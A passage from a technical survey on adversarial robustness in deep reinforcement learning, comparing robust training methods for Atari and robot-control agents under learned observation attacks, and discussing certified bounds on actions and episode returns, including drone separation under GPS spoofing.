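Liang and colleagues tested DQN agents at 3/255 with the PGD, MinBest and PA-AD attacks. MinBest uses FGSM to make the agent's preferred action less likely. PA-AD trains an attacker by reinforcement learning to reduce the return over the whole episode. The table gives the returns under the three attacks in that order.

| Game | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN |
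|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / 20.6 / 18.7 | 21.0 / 19.5 / 13.2 | 21.0 / 20.8 / 19.7 |
| BankHeist | 1,176 / 1,024 / 489 | 1,176 / 928 / 508 | 1,214 / 1,045 / 754 |
| Freeway | 30.0 / 18.3 / 9.5 | 33.2 / 16.4 / 10.8 | 31.4 / 19.8 / 12.3 |
| RoadRunner | 20,678 / 4,214 / 5,516 | 38,576 / 8,476 / 1,290 | 38,720 / 10,545 / 8,239 |

On RoadRunner, the RADIAL agent kept 86% of its nominal return under PGD but only 3% under PA-AD, which uses a learned attacker. WocaR-DQN did better under PA-AD but still lost more than 80% of its nominal return of 44,156. Its lead over SA-DQN there is also uncertain, because the returns varied by thousands of points between episodes.

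WocaR-DQN's small advantage under PGD depends on how well Liang and colleagues reproduced RADIAL. On BankHeist, their RADIAL agent scored 1,176 at 3/255. The original RADIAL agent scored 1,348, higher than WocaR-DQN's 1,214. The advantage under PA-AD is larger, but nobody ran that attack on the original agents in these experiments. WocaR-DQN took about 18 hours to train, compared with 17 for RADIAL-DQN and 35 for SA-DQN.

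The next table gives the nominal return on the robot tasks, followed by the lowest return under five attacks. PA-ATLA, which had the best earlier results on several of these tasks, alternates between training the agent and training a PA-AD attacker.

| Task | ε | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | PA-ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0.15 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 4,724 / 2,674 | 6,289 / 3,840 | 6,032 / 4,269 |
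| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,705 / 856 | 3,740 / 1,439 | 3,449 / 1,529 | 3,616 / 2,390 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 4,156 / 2,722 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 4,292 / −1,296 | 5,076 / 1,544 | 5,469 / 2,986 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

WocaR-PPO has the highest attacked return on every task, though its lead over PA-ATLA on Ant is small. On Walker2d, RADIAL-PPO earned about 1,100 more than WocaR-PPO without an attack and still earned 4,494 under MAD, but a PA-AD attacker reduced its return to 1,395. Liang and colleagues trained 100 attackers of each learned type and kept the lowest result.

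WocaR-PPO also needed less training than competing methods. On Hopper, it took 2 million steps and 2.3 hours, compared with 4 million steps and 3.2 hours for RADIAL-PPO and 5 million steps and 5.2 hours for PA-ATLA. RADIAL's bounds are quick to compute, which saves time on each step, but the method may need more steps. When Liang and colleagues stopped its training after 2 million steps on Walker2d, its nominal return was 2,143 instead of 5,251.

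The Walker2d agent trained with WocaR-PPO lowered its body, while the one trained with PA-ATLA hopped on one leg. Liang and colleagues suggest the hop may be a sign of overfitting to one attacker. The lowered body fits a method that favours safer situations as well as stable actions.

When parts of WocaR-PPO were removed one at a time, performance under attack fell without the state weight. Adding that weight to SA-PPO improved SA-PPO on all four tasks. On Hopper, WocaR-PPO still did better than PA-ATLA when neither method penalized changes in the action, which suggests that most of WocaR-PPO's advantage comes from the worst-case value.

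## Combining the losses and testing them against learned attackers

The attack that cut a RADIAL agent's return on Walker2d from 5,251 to 1,395 came from a network trained by trial and error to make the agent fail. Later work trains agents against such networks, combines the losses described so far, and tests the combinations against thousands of attackers.

### Training an attacker

The SA-MDP analysis showed that finding the best attacker against a fixed agent is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The agent becomes part of the attacker's environment, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's.

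*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) turned this into a practical attack, which later papers call SA-RL. A network takes the true state and outputs a perturbation, which the attack clips to the budget. PPO trains the network using the negative of the agent's reward. SA-RL doesn't need the agent's weights or gradients, but it has to run the agent in the environment many times. It can also learn multi-step strategies, for example ones that get slightly lower reward for the attacker now but bring a robot into a position from which it will fall.

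On Half-Cheetah, an ordinary PPO agent had a return of 7,117 without an attack and 489 under Robust SARSA (RS), an older attack that learns a Q-function for the frozen agent. SA-RL reduced the return to −660 by making the robot run backwards. On Ant, the corresponding returns were 5,687, 268 and −872.

In theory, SA-RL finds the strongest attacker, but a trained network only approximates it. In the 2021 tests, SA-RL reduced an SA-PPO agent's return on Walker2d from 4,487 to 2,908. An agent with the same nominal return, probably the same one, had already dropped to 2,076 in the 2020 tests, which included a combination of the RS and MAD attacks that the 2021 tests left out. Liang and colleagues later reduced an SA-PPO agent with this nominal return to 1,042, using a set of attacks that included PA-AD.

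PA-AD reduces the number of outputs that the attacker's network has to learn. With SA-RL, the network must learn how to perturb all 111 numbers that an Ant agent observes. Andam and colleagues describe PA-AD's network as choosing a target action for the agent, which takes only eight numbers per step because the robot has eight joints. A gradient step (FGSM) then looks for a perturbation within the budget that moves the agent towards that action. However, PA-AD requires access to the agent's gradients, and a single gradient step can miss a perturbation that would have worked.

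### Training the agent and the attacker together

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) puts the learned attacker into the training loop. The attacker first trains against a frozen agent, then the agent trains on the observations the frozen attacker produces, and these steps repeat.

With a fixed attacker, the agent faces a partially observable problem, in which memory can help. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that must cross a grid to a target while avoiding traps. The agent uses an exact table of values instead of a neural network, but an attacker allowed to shift its observed position by one cell can still make it run into a trap repeatedly. Smoothing the policy's output doesn't solve this, because the right action differs between neighbouring cells. A solver for partially observable problems found a policy with eight memory states that earned almost the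 full reward under the same attack.

For the robot tasks, they therefore tried ATLA with both an ordinary network and an LSTM, which carries information from one step to the next. They also added SA-PPO's penalty on how far a perturbation can move the action (the SA penalty). The table gives the nominal return and the lowest return under six kinds of attack. For each entry, they trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

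| Task | SA-PPO | ATLA, no memory | ATLA, LSTM | ATLA, LSTM and SA penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 / 1,076 | 2,559 / 976 | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,291 / 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 3,842 / 3,239 |
| Ant | 4,292 / 2,511 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,359 / 3,765 |
| Half-Cheetah | 3,632 / 3,028 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

The SA penalty helped most on Ant, which has by far the largest observation, and made almost no difference on Walker2d. Without memory or the penalty, ATLA had a lower attacked return than SA-PPO on all four tasks. The paper's text states the opposite for Hopper and Walker2d, but its figures contradict this. The SA penalty alone wasn't enough either. On Hopper, none of the tested penalty weights raised SA-PPO's attacked return to ATLA's, and the largest weight cut the nominal return to 1,436.

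More recent tests confirm that ATLA is fragile without the penalty. Andam and colleagues trained ATLA agents with neither memory nor the penalty and tested them against a much larger set of attackers. On Walker2d, the return of an agent trained against SA-RL fell from 6,132 to 222, and the return of one trained against PA-AD fell from 5,781 to 1,624.

They also found a mistake in the original code for SGLD, the noisy gradient search used to compute the SA penalty. An extra factor made the noise too small, especially early in training, so the search barely moved away from the true observation, where the gradient is zero. Later code, including the code for ATLA, inherited the mistake. The penalty in the last column of the table may therefore have been weaker than intended.

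### Bounds that contain two penalties

RADIAL and WocaR-RL agents also did better with the SA penalty. In their September 2026 paper on regularization, Andam and colleagues try to explain why by deriving new upper bounds on the gap between the nominal return J(π) and the worst-case return J(π_wc). The earlier bound, which justifies the SA penalty, is a constant times the average total variation distance D_TV between the agent's ordinary and attacked action probabilities. The bound for RADIAL has two terms:

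J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ −[1/(1 − γ)] × average A(s, a) + [2γ max|A| / (1 − γ)²] × average D_TV

Both averages are over the states the agent visits without an attack. In the first term, a is the action the agent takes under attack and A is its ordinary advantage, so this term measures how much return the changed actions lose directly. It is RADIAL's loss for PPO without the clipping. The second term is the SA penalty with a different constant. It is needed because an attacked agent ends up in different states, where its mistakes may reduce the return more.

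Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and an attacker can make the agent choose a wrong action with probability 0.001 at each step. If a wrong action lowers only that step's reward, by 0.5, the true loss is 0.05. The new bound's first term is also 0.05 and its second is 9.9, so the bound is 9.95, compared with 20 for the earlier bound. If a wrong action turns every reward from 1 to −1 forever, its advantage is −200. The true loss is then 18.2, the earlier bound is still 20, and the new bound is 3,980.

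The new bound is therefore better when mistakes are easy to correct, but can be far worse when they are not. It is never larger than the earlier bound would be if the largest advantage replaced the largest reward. The new bound gives a reason to combine the two penalties, but doesn't show that the combination must work better than either penalty alone.

RADIAL picks the worst centre of the bell curve separately for each sampled action, so a single perturbation may not be able to produce all the centres it uses at one state. Choosing them separately can only increase the first term, so the bound still holds.

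The bound for WocaR-RL looks similar:

J(π) − J(π_wc) ≤ −[1/(1 − γ)] × average A_wc(s, a) + 2 × (the earlier bound)

Here A_wc is the worst-case advantage, and the actions come from the agent without an attack. A standard identity, which Andam and colleagues use in their proofs, makes the average of A_wc divided by 1 − γ equal to the gap. The inequality therefore reduces to gap ≤ −gap + 2 × (earlier bound), which is the earlier bound rearranged. If the gap is 10 and the earlier bound is 15, the new bound is −10 + 30 = 20. The new bound can never be tighter than the earlier one, and it can't explain why WocaR-RL's loss helps.

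Another of their results, a lower bound on how much the worst-case return improves when training updates the policy, explains this better. The bound rises when the new policy prefers actions with a high worst-case advantage under the old policy, and falls as D_TV grows. WocaR-RL trains the agent to prefer such actions, and the SA penalty keeps D_TV small.

### A penalty weight that changes during training

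Andam and colleagues also use the bounds to adjust the penalty weight λ during training, in a family of methods they call RaC (Robustness as a Constraint). RaC-SA and RaC-Radial maximize the nominal return while trying to keep the bound on the gap below a tolerance, which is a fraction η of the current return. After each batch of runs, the weight changes according to

λ ← max{ 0, λ + ν(C − η|J|) }

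where C is the estimated bound and ν is a learning rate. If the return is 100 and η = 0.2, the tolerance is 20. With ν = 0.001, a bound of 50 raises λ by 0.03, and a bound of 15 lowers it by 0.005. A third method, RaC-Mono, uses the lower limit on improvement and raises λ when it can't show that the worst-case return has stayed at least as high as before.

The tolerance is very strict because the bound is loose. With γ = 0.99, an agent that earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step has a return of 100, so η = 0.2 gives it a tolerance of 20. The SA bound is 20,000 times the average D_TV, so the average D_TV must stay below 0.001. RaC estimates D_TV from the KL divergence, and by that estimate the tolerance typically allows a perturbation to move the centre of an action's bell curve by only 0.2% of its standard deviation. Training may never meet this limit, in which case λ would rise to the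 maximum the researchers had set, between 0.05 and 1, and stay there as a fixed weight.

In practice, RaC doesn't enforce the bounds exactly. It replaces the largest possible reward or advantage with the largest one in the latest batch, which may be lower than the true maximum. It also drops the terms that account for the difference between the old and new policies, relying on PPO's clipping to keep this difference small. Andam and colleagues calculate how far these approximations could let RaC exceed its tolerance. In the example above, if an update changes the policy by an average D_TV of 0.01, RaC-SA could exceed its tolerance by up to 400. The largest possible loss is only 200, so the constraint guides training but doesn't guarantee anything about the finished agent.

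### 2,328 attackers for each agent

To compare these methods, Andam and colleagues trained 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 RS attackers against each agent, varying settings such as learning rates. They ran each attacker for 1,000 episodes. Testing one agent took about 1,380 processor-hours.

The importance-sampling paper measured how poorly an attacker's settings transfer between agents. It identified the strongest 5% of 432 PA-AD settings against each of six defences, and the six sets overlapped little. For RS, even 56 randomly chosen settings produced no attack stronger than the best one from a systematic search.

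The table shows the nominal return and the lowest return under any of the 2,328 attackers, using the budgets from earlier work.

| Method | Half-Cheetah, 0.15 | Hopper, 0.075 | Walker2d, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL and SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
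| WocaR-RL and SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |

Adding the SA penalty raised the attacked return of RADIAL and WocaR-RL on every task. RADIAL gained the most on Walker2d, where RADIAL and the SA penalty each failed alone but together kept 87% of the nominal return. On Hopper, however, neither combination beat the SA penalty alone by more than the noise.

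A RaC method has the highest attacked return on each task, but no single RaC method is best on all three, and each has a clear failure. RaC-Radial did worse than plain RADIAL on Half-Cheetah. RaC-SA did slightly worse than the fixed SA penalty on Hopper and lost more than a third of its nominal return there. On Walker2d, RaC-Mono's attacked return was 2,841 lower than that of WocaR-RL with the SA penalty.

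RaC also needs tuning, because it replaces one weight with a tolerance, a learning rate for λ and a maximum for λ. With a tolerance of 10%, RaC-Radial earned 888 on Half-Cheetah under RS attacks, compared with 4,680 at 20%. On Walker2d, RaC-SA earned 4,858 at 10% and 1,679 at 50%. The RS results in the main comparison match the best of the three tolerances for each task, so the table shows RaC with the tolerance already tuned for each task.

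The agents often lost more return than their tolerance allowed. On Walker2d, the RaC-SA agent trained with a 10% tolerance lost 33% of its return under the strongest attack. On Hopper, RaC-SA and RaC-Radial, both trained with a 20% tolerance, lost 53% and 43%. The tolerance applies to discounted return, while these losses are in undiscounted return, so they aren't directly comparable. But the large gaps are consistent with the concern that the constraint doesn't hold in practice.

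The returns under attack also vary widely between episodes. On Walker2d, the SA agent scores 401 with a standard deviation of 2,097, and RaC-Radial scores 4,644 with a standard deviation of 1,333. The scores are interquartile means, which leave out the best and worst quarters of the episodes, so an agent that falls over immediately in a fifth of its episodes could score as well as one that never falls. Because an interquartile mean isn't an expected return, it doesn't give a strict upper bound on the worst-case return.

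The way the agents were chosen also favours high reported returns. For each method, Andam and colleagues trained agents with many different settings and kept those with good nominal returns. They discarded agents that did badly against 40 RS attackers, ran the full test on the rest, and reported the one with the best attacked return. The 2021 ATLA results are instead for the median of 21 agents.

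These differences make it hard to compare the 2026 figures with those in the original papers. The SA agent whose score fell from 6,129 to 401 on Walker2d is a different agent from the one whose score fell from 4,487 to 2,908 in 2021, so the larger drop can't be attributed to better attackers alone. RADIAL also had only 2 million training steps in the 2026 test, which Liang and colleagues had already found too few on Walker2d.

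WocaR-RL is the least comparable. The 2026 test removed the original method's weighted SA penalty to isolate the worst-case loss, so the collapse to 185 isn't a result for the published method. The version with the SA penalty is closer, but Andam and colleagues report two problems with the original code. It omits the weight for important states, so the published finding that this weight helps is hard to check. It also computes the actions an attacker could force for a perturbation of 0.01 on every task, although the attacks in the tests used budgets of 0.05 to 0.15.

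### Estimating the attacked return from ordinary runs

WocaR-RL trains a second network to estimate the worst-case return. Andam and colleagues' adversarial importance sampling (Advis) estimates it from the agent's ordinary training runs, without a second network.

Importance sampling uses runs from one policy to estimate how well another would do, giving more weight to runs the second policy would produce more often. In Advis, the second policy is the agent under attack. As in RADIAL, guaranteed bounds give the lowest probability the agent could assign to each good action in the run under a perturbation, and the highest for each bad one. To weight a run, Advis divides each of these probabilities by the action's original probability, then multiplies the ratios from all the steps.

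Suppose an agent earns 100 in one run by taking ten good actions, and an attack would make each action 0.9 times as likely. The run's weight is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35. In another run, the agent earns 20 by taking ten bad actions, and the attack would make each action 1.1 times as likely, so the weight is 1.1¹⁰ = 2.59. The ordinary average return is 60, but the weighted average is (0.35 × 100 + 2.59 × 20) / (0.35 + 2.59), or about 29. Advis can train the agent to raise the weighted average or to reduce the gap between it and the ordinary average. No version of the loss worked best on every task.

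Because the weights are products, they can shrink towards zero or grow very large over long runs. Advis therefore raises ε gradually, uses short windows of each run and limits extreme weights. These changes make training more stable, but it then reflects the return over a whole episode less accurately.

The estimate doesn't describe the strongest attacker. Like RADIAL, Advis picks the worst probability separately for each sampled action, so there may be no perturbation that produces them all. It also uses ordinary advantages to identify bad actions, and these are calculated as if the attack stops after the current step.

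In the same 2,328-attacker test, Advis's returns under attack were 4,111 on Half-Cheetah, 1,569 on Hopper and 2,155 on Walker2d. These were higher than the returns of the SA penalty, RADIAL, WocaR-RL and both kinds of ATLA, each used alone. But RADIAL combined with the SA penalty did better than Advis on Half-Cheetah and Walker2d. With batches of similar size, Advis trained faster than the other robust methods, taking 1.67 hours compared with 2.19 for the SA penalty and 2.40 for RADIAL.

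Advis's lead over the SA penalty on Walker2d depends on how many attackers the average includes. Andam and colleagues also averaged each agent's returns over only the strongest few percent of attackers. Advis did better when the average covered the strongest 2% or less, but the SA agent did better when it covered more. This suggests only a few attackers made the SA agent collapse. If 2% of attackers can make it collapse, a test with 30 randomly chosen attackers has a 55% chance of missing them all.

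### Drones with false positions

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of penalty to a more practical problem, keeping small delivery drones apart. Each drone broadcasts its GPS position, so false GPS signals can corrupt a drone's data about itself and its neighbours. The drones share a trained policy that tells each one to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. At each step, with probability R, an attack replaces the true observation with a false one, which can shift each position coordinate by up to 60 metres, speeds by up to 2 metres per second and headings by up to 5 degrees.

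Training begins with an ordinary PPO agent, which the researchers freeze and use as a teacher. The teacher's value estimate V then determines the false observation:

Ξ = S − κ · sign(∇V(S))

Here S is the true observation and κ contains the limit for each coordinate. This is a single gradient step, like FGSM, towards an observation with a lower estimated value. The new policy trains on a mixture of true and false observations, with two penalties added to its PPO loss. An invariance penalty measures the KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities for S and for Ξ, much like the SA penalty. An anchoring penalty keeps the policy's behaviour on true observations close to the teacher's.

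In simulation, Zongo and colleagues counted how often two drones came within 100 metres of each other. This almost never happened until about 25% of observations were false with the ordinary policy, or about 35% with the new one. When 95% were false, the drones came that close roughly 18 times per episode with the ordinary policy and 5 times with the new one. Both penalties were necessary. Without anchoring, the drones came too close even when every observation was true, and without the invariance penalty, performance fell sharply once more than half of the observations were false.

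The experiments compare the new policy only with one that had no robust training, and include no learned attacker. Zongo and colleagues also point out that real GPS attacks often shift a position slowly and consistently over many steps, while their attack is independent at each step. They expect the improvement to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

They also prove a bound on the lost return. If the average KL divergence between the action probabilities for S and Ξ is at most B, and no Q-value exceeds Q_max in size, the expected loss is at most

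[γR/(1 − γ)] × Q_max × √(2B)

With γ = 0.99, R = 0.35 and B = 0.0002, this is about 0.69 Q_max.

This bound doesn't cover every attacker. The proof compares the policy's behaviour on the true observation with its behaviour on one particular false observation, and B limits only that difference. Suppose a drone has the same action probabilities for S and Ξ, so B = 0, but another allowed observation makes it speed up towards its neighbour. The formula then gives a loss of zero, but an attacker who shows the drone that other observation could cause a collision. With six aircraft and four corruptible numbers per aircraft, the allowed region has more than 16 million corners, and the training penalty checks only one of them at each state.

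The corner this attack checks may also not be dangerous. Like the weak critic-based attack on PPO in 2020, it looks for an observation with a low value V. A false observation that places another drone very close has a low value, but it may only make the agent keep a larger distance. Hiding a drone that really is close would be more dangerous, but that observation would usually have a high value.

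To cover every attacker within the limits, B would have to bound the largest KL divergence over the whole allowed region. A convex relaxation could provide such a bound. The bound would also have to hold on average over the states the drones reach under attack, because the proof adds up the losses from successive corrupted decisions.

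## From a certified action to a certified episode

An action certificate covers a single state, but anyone who deploys an agent needs to know how the whole episode will go. In a deterministic environment, the guarantee extends to the episode if the verifier can certify the action at every step.

### When every action has a certificate

Suppose that the policy, transitions and rewards are deterministic and that every episode starts in the same state s₀. We run the agent once without an attack and record the states s₀, s₁, s₂, …. At each recorded state sₜ, the verifier proves that the policy picks the same action for every observation in B(sₜ), the set of observations the attacker may show.

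Now an attacker changes what the agent sees, starting at the first step. The true state is still s₀ and the altered observation lies in B(s₀), so the agent takes the recorded action and the environment moves to s₁, as before. The same reasoning applies at s₁ and each later state, so by induction the attacked run goes through the same states and earns the same return as the recorded one. The proof makes no assumption about how the attacker chooses its perturbations, so it covers learned attackers that plan many steps ahead.

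If the policy has memory, as an LSTM does, earlier perturbations can also change its stored state, so each certificate must cover those changes too.

If the environment involves chance, the argument applies to only one random outcome at a time. Certifying one run doesn't guarantee the next, in which the ball or the traffic may start somewhere else. Sampling can partly fill this gap. If the verifier certifies every step of 50 independent runs, then with 95% confidence it could certify every step of at least 94% of runs under the same conditions.

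### One open step

Suppose the verifier certifies every recorded state except s₁₀, where an attacker may be able to make a car brake instead of accelerate. The certificates for s₁₁, s₁₂ and the rest remain true, but the car may now pass through states that the verifier has not checked, where the attacker might control every action. Oikarinen and colleagues make this objection to the ACR.

A run of 1,000 steps with an ACR of 0.994 has six open steps. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, as before, the largest possible loss is 200, and the SA-MDP analysis bounds the lost return at 20,000 times the average share of changed actions. If the attacker can change the action at every open step, and these steps carry 0.6% of the discounted weight, the bound is 0.006 × 20,000 = 120. The agent could therefore lose up to 60% of the full range of returns, even though 99.4% of its actions are certified.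 This figure is calculated from the stated assumptions and is not a measured loss.

The result also depends on where the open steps fall, which the ACR doesn't record. If they are the first six steps of the run, they carry 5.9% of the discounted weight, and the bound is about 1,170, which is useless. If they are steps 500 to 505, the bound is 7.7.

In a deterministic environment, the induction argument gives a better limit. The attacker can't change anything before the first open step, so if that is step t, the attacker can take away at most 200 × 0.99ᵗ. For t = 500 this is 1.3. If each step is open with probability 0.006, independently of the others, the limit averages about 75 rather than 120.

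### Following every action the bounds allow

To establish more about what happens after an open step, the verifier has to check the states an attack could lead to. Oikarinen and colleagues define the absolute worst-case reward (AWC), a measure based on this check for policies with a fixed list of actions.

At each state, the search uses guaranteed bounds on each action's Q-value to find the actions an attacker might force, as WocaR-RL does. For example, if the Q-value lies between 4.1 and 5.0 for "up", between 3.2 and 4.3 for "down", and between 1.0 and 2.0 for "stay", an attacker might force "up" or "down" but not "stay". The search tries each action the attacker might force, moves to the next state, computes new bounds and branches again. AWC is the lowest total reward of any branch.

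Every run a real attacker could cause is one of these branches. AWC is therefore a lower bound on the worst-case return, as long as the policy and environment are both deterministic. If every step has a certificate, there is only one branch, and the search amounts to the induction argument.

The number of runs to check grows exponentially with the number of open steps. Two possible actions at each of six steps give 64 runs, which are easy to check, but two at each of 80 steps give about 10²⁴. Li and colleagues describe a later framework, CROP, which obtains lower bounds on return by adaptively searching over possible action changes.

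Oikarinen and colleagues also propose the greedy worst-case reward (GWC), which follows a single branch. At each state it takes the possible action with the lowest Q-value or, for an A3C agent, the lowest probability. This needs only one run, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the episode.

GWC isn't a lower bound on the reward under attack, because the branch it follows may not be the worst. Suppose an attacker can force either of two actions, with Q-values of 5 and 6. GWC follows the first, after which every action is certified and the agent earns 5. The second leads to a state where the attacker can cause a crash, and the agent earns 0. AWC is therefore 0, while GWC is 5. The greedy search picks the wrong branch because Q-values estimate the reward without further attacks.

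GWC can also be too pessimistic. Loose bounds may include actions that no allowed perturbation would produce, so the greedy search may follow a run that no attacker could cause. GWC can therefore be higher or lower than the true worst-case return, but never lower than AWC.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared greedy worst-case reward (GWC) with absolute worst-case reward (AWC) on the opening of Freeway, where a RADIAL-DQN agent had 80 frames to earn its first point. They used 20 episodes at each perturbation budget. GWC and AWC agreed in every episode at 1.0/255, 1.2/255 and 1.5/255, and in 37 of 40 episodes at 1.3/255 and 1.4/255. GWC was too high in the other three. The action certification rate (ACR) followed AWC less closely.

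The researchers regard this as support for using GWC as an estimate. But the test covers one agent in one game, and only the first 80 frames, because AWC takes too long to compute for longer runs. A full episode gives the greedy search many more chances to miss a worse branch. All three errors made the agent look more robust than AWC could guarantee, and GWC can differ from AWC only in that direction.

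### Certification rates beside returns

The table shows results at a budget of 1/255, averaged over 20 runs. PGD is the ten-step attack.

| Game | Agent | Return under PGD | GWC | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,237 | 1,197 | 0.976 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,350 | 1,345 | 0.981 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-A3C | 975 | 852 | 0.718 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.000 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.4 | 33.3 | 0.998 |
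| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 1.000 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0.894 |
| Pong | RADIAL-A3C | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0.755 |
| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 44,300 | 0 | 0.602 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,445 | 45,770 | 0.994 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-A3C | 31,960 | 31,885 | 0.923 |

On Pong, more than a tenth of the RADIAL-DQN agent's actions lack a certificate, but the agent lost no points under the greedy search. This fits RADIAL's loss, which allows overlap between similar actions. Only SA-DQN's result supports the induction argument, because every one of its actions has a certificate. RADIAL's perfect GWC suggests that its uncertified actions are harmless but doesn't prove it.

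A high ACR doesn't imply good play, because a policy that ignores its observations would have an ACR of 1. On Freeway, the version of RADIAL-DQN that bounds the ordinary loss had a higher ACR than the version that uses the overlap loss (1.000 against 0.998), but its score was about a third lower.

On RoadRunner, RADIAL-DQN's GWC is slightly higher than its nominal return of 44,495. The difference is within the noise, but AWC could never exceed the nominal return in a deterministic game, because the unattacked run is always one of the branches it searches.

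### Weak attacks or loose bounds on RoadRunner

SA-DQN's results on RoadRunner are the hardest to interpret. PGD barely reduced the agent's score, but its GWC was 0 in every run. AWC can't exceed GWC and the score can't go below zero, so an exhaustive search for AWC would also give 0. The bounds therefore guarantee nothing about this agent's return, which could be anywhere from 0 to about 44,300 in the worst case.

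Some evidence suggests the bounds are loose. Zhang and colleagues reported an ACR of 0.475 for SA-DQN on this game, Oikarinen and colleagues reported 0.602, and *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) reports 0.819. The returns under PGD were almost the same all three times, between about 44,300 and 45,000. The trained agents may have differed, but so may the methods used to compute the bounds. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) notes that SA-DQN trains with a tighter relaxation than RADIAL does. A verifier that applied plain IBP to SA-DQN would therefore be using bounds that its training had not kept narrow.

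There is also evidence, though at larger budgets, that attacks can be too weak to reveal a problem. At 5/255, RADIAL-DQN scored 23,820 on RoadRunner under the original ten-step PGD attack. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022), 30 steps of PGD reduced its score to 7,195, while three attacks based on FGSM left it above 21,000. SA-DQN scored 3,350 with ten steps and 985 with 30. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021), which introduced the PA-AD attack, reports the same kind of collapse for RADIAL-DQN at 3/255 that Liang and colleagues later found.

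Even attacks with the same name can differ in strength. Under the MinBest attack at 3/255, SA-DQN scored 25,548 in the 2025 paper but only 4,214 in the tests by Liang and colleagues.

At the 1/255 budget, neither 50-step PGD nor MinBest noticeably hurt SA-DQN. But both attacks only try to change the current action and don't search for the changes that would reduce the reward most. The large variation in ACR makes it likely that many of the open steps are open only because the bounds are loose. GWC could still be 0 even if only a few of them were truly dangerous.

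Researchers could run branch-and-bound on a sample of open steps. If it certified most of them, that would show the original bounds were too loose. If it instead found many perturbations that change the action, researchers would still need to find out whether an attacker could combine them to do harm.

Certificates become much rarer above the budget used in training. In the 2025 results on RoadRunner, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN had ACRs of 0.819 and 0.956 at 1/255 but 0 at 3/255, although both still scored about 20,000 points under PGD at the larger budget. Training at a larger budget can help, but it lowers the nominal return. In the 2024 paper, a RADIAL-DQN agent trained at 5/255 scored 34,826 under PGD at that budget, compared with 23,248 for one trained at 1/255. Its nominal return was 35,160, compared with 46,224 for the agent trained at 1/255.

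### Choosing the action with the best guarantee

When a verifier can't certify an action, the agent still has to act. The methods so far keep the policy's original choice and report that it lacks a certificate. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) instead uses the bounds to choose the action. Its method, CARRL, works with a DQN agent that has already had ordinary training.

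The agent receives an observation ŝ that may be false, but the true state lies within a known distance ε of ŝ. For each action, CARRL computes a guaranteed lower bound on the network's Q-value over all states within that distance. It then takes the action with the highest lower bound.

Suppose a robot is approaching a pedestrian. At the pedestrian's observed position, going straight has a Q-value of 0.8 and turning left has 0.6, so an ordinary DQN agent would go straight. Over all the positions where the pedestrian might be, the bounds place "straight" between 0.2 and 0.9 and "left" between 0.5 and 0.7. CARRL turns left because its lower bound, 0.5, is higher than the 0.2 for going straight.

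The lower bound comes from a convex relaxation, which gives a linear function w·s + c that is never above the network's Q-value. With an ℓ∞ budget, the lowest value of this function over the possible states is

Q_low(ŝ, a) = w·ŝ + c − Σᵢ εᵢ|wᵢ|

Each coordinate i has its own limit εᵢ, since a robot may know its goal exactly but the pedestrian's position only roughly. If the pedestrian's two coordinates have weights of 0.3 and −0.1 and each is uncertain by 0.2 metres, the uncertainty lowers the bound by 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.08.

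CARRL also provides a certificate that bounds how much worse the chosen action can be than the best action for the true state. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020), a longer version of the work, describes this certificate. In the example, no action can have a Q-value above 0.9 and turning left has at least 0.5, so turning left is at most 0.4 worse than the best action. Unlike the action certificates described earlier, this bound doesn't show that the agent would have chosen the same action without the attack.

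### CARRL in navigation and other tasks

The main test was a simulation in which an agent moves at one metre per second and picks one of 11 heading changes, up to 30 degrees to either side. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and −0.25 for hitting another moving agent. The attack changed only the other agent's observed position, by up to 0.23 metres per coordinate, and used a version of FGSM to push the policy towards its worst action.

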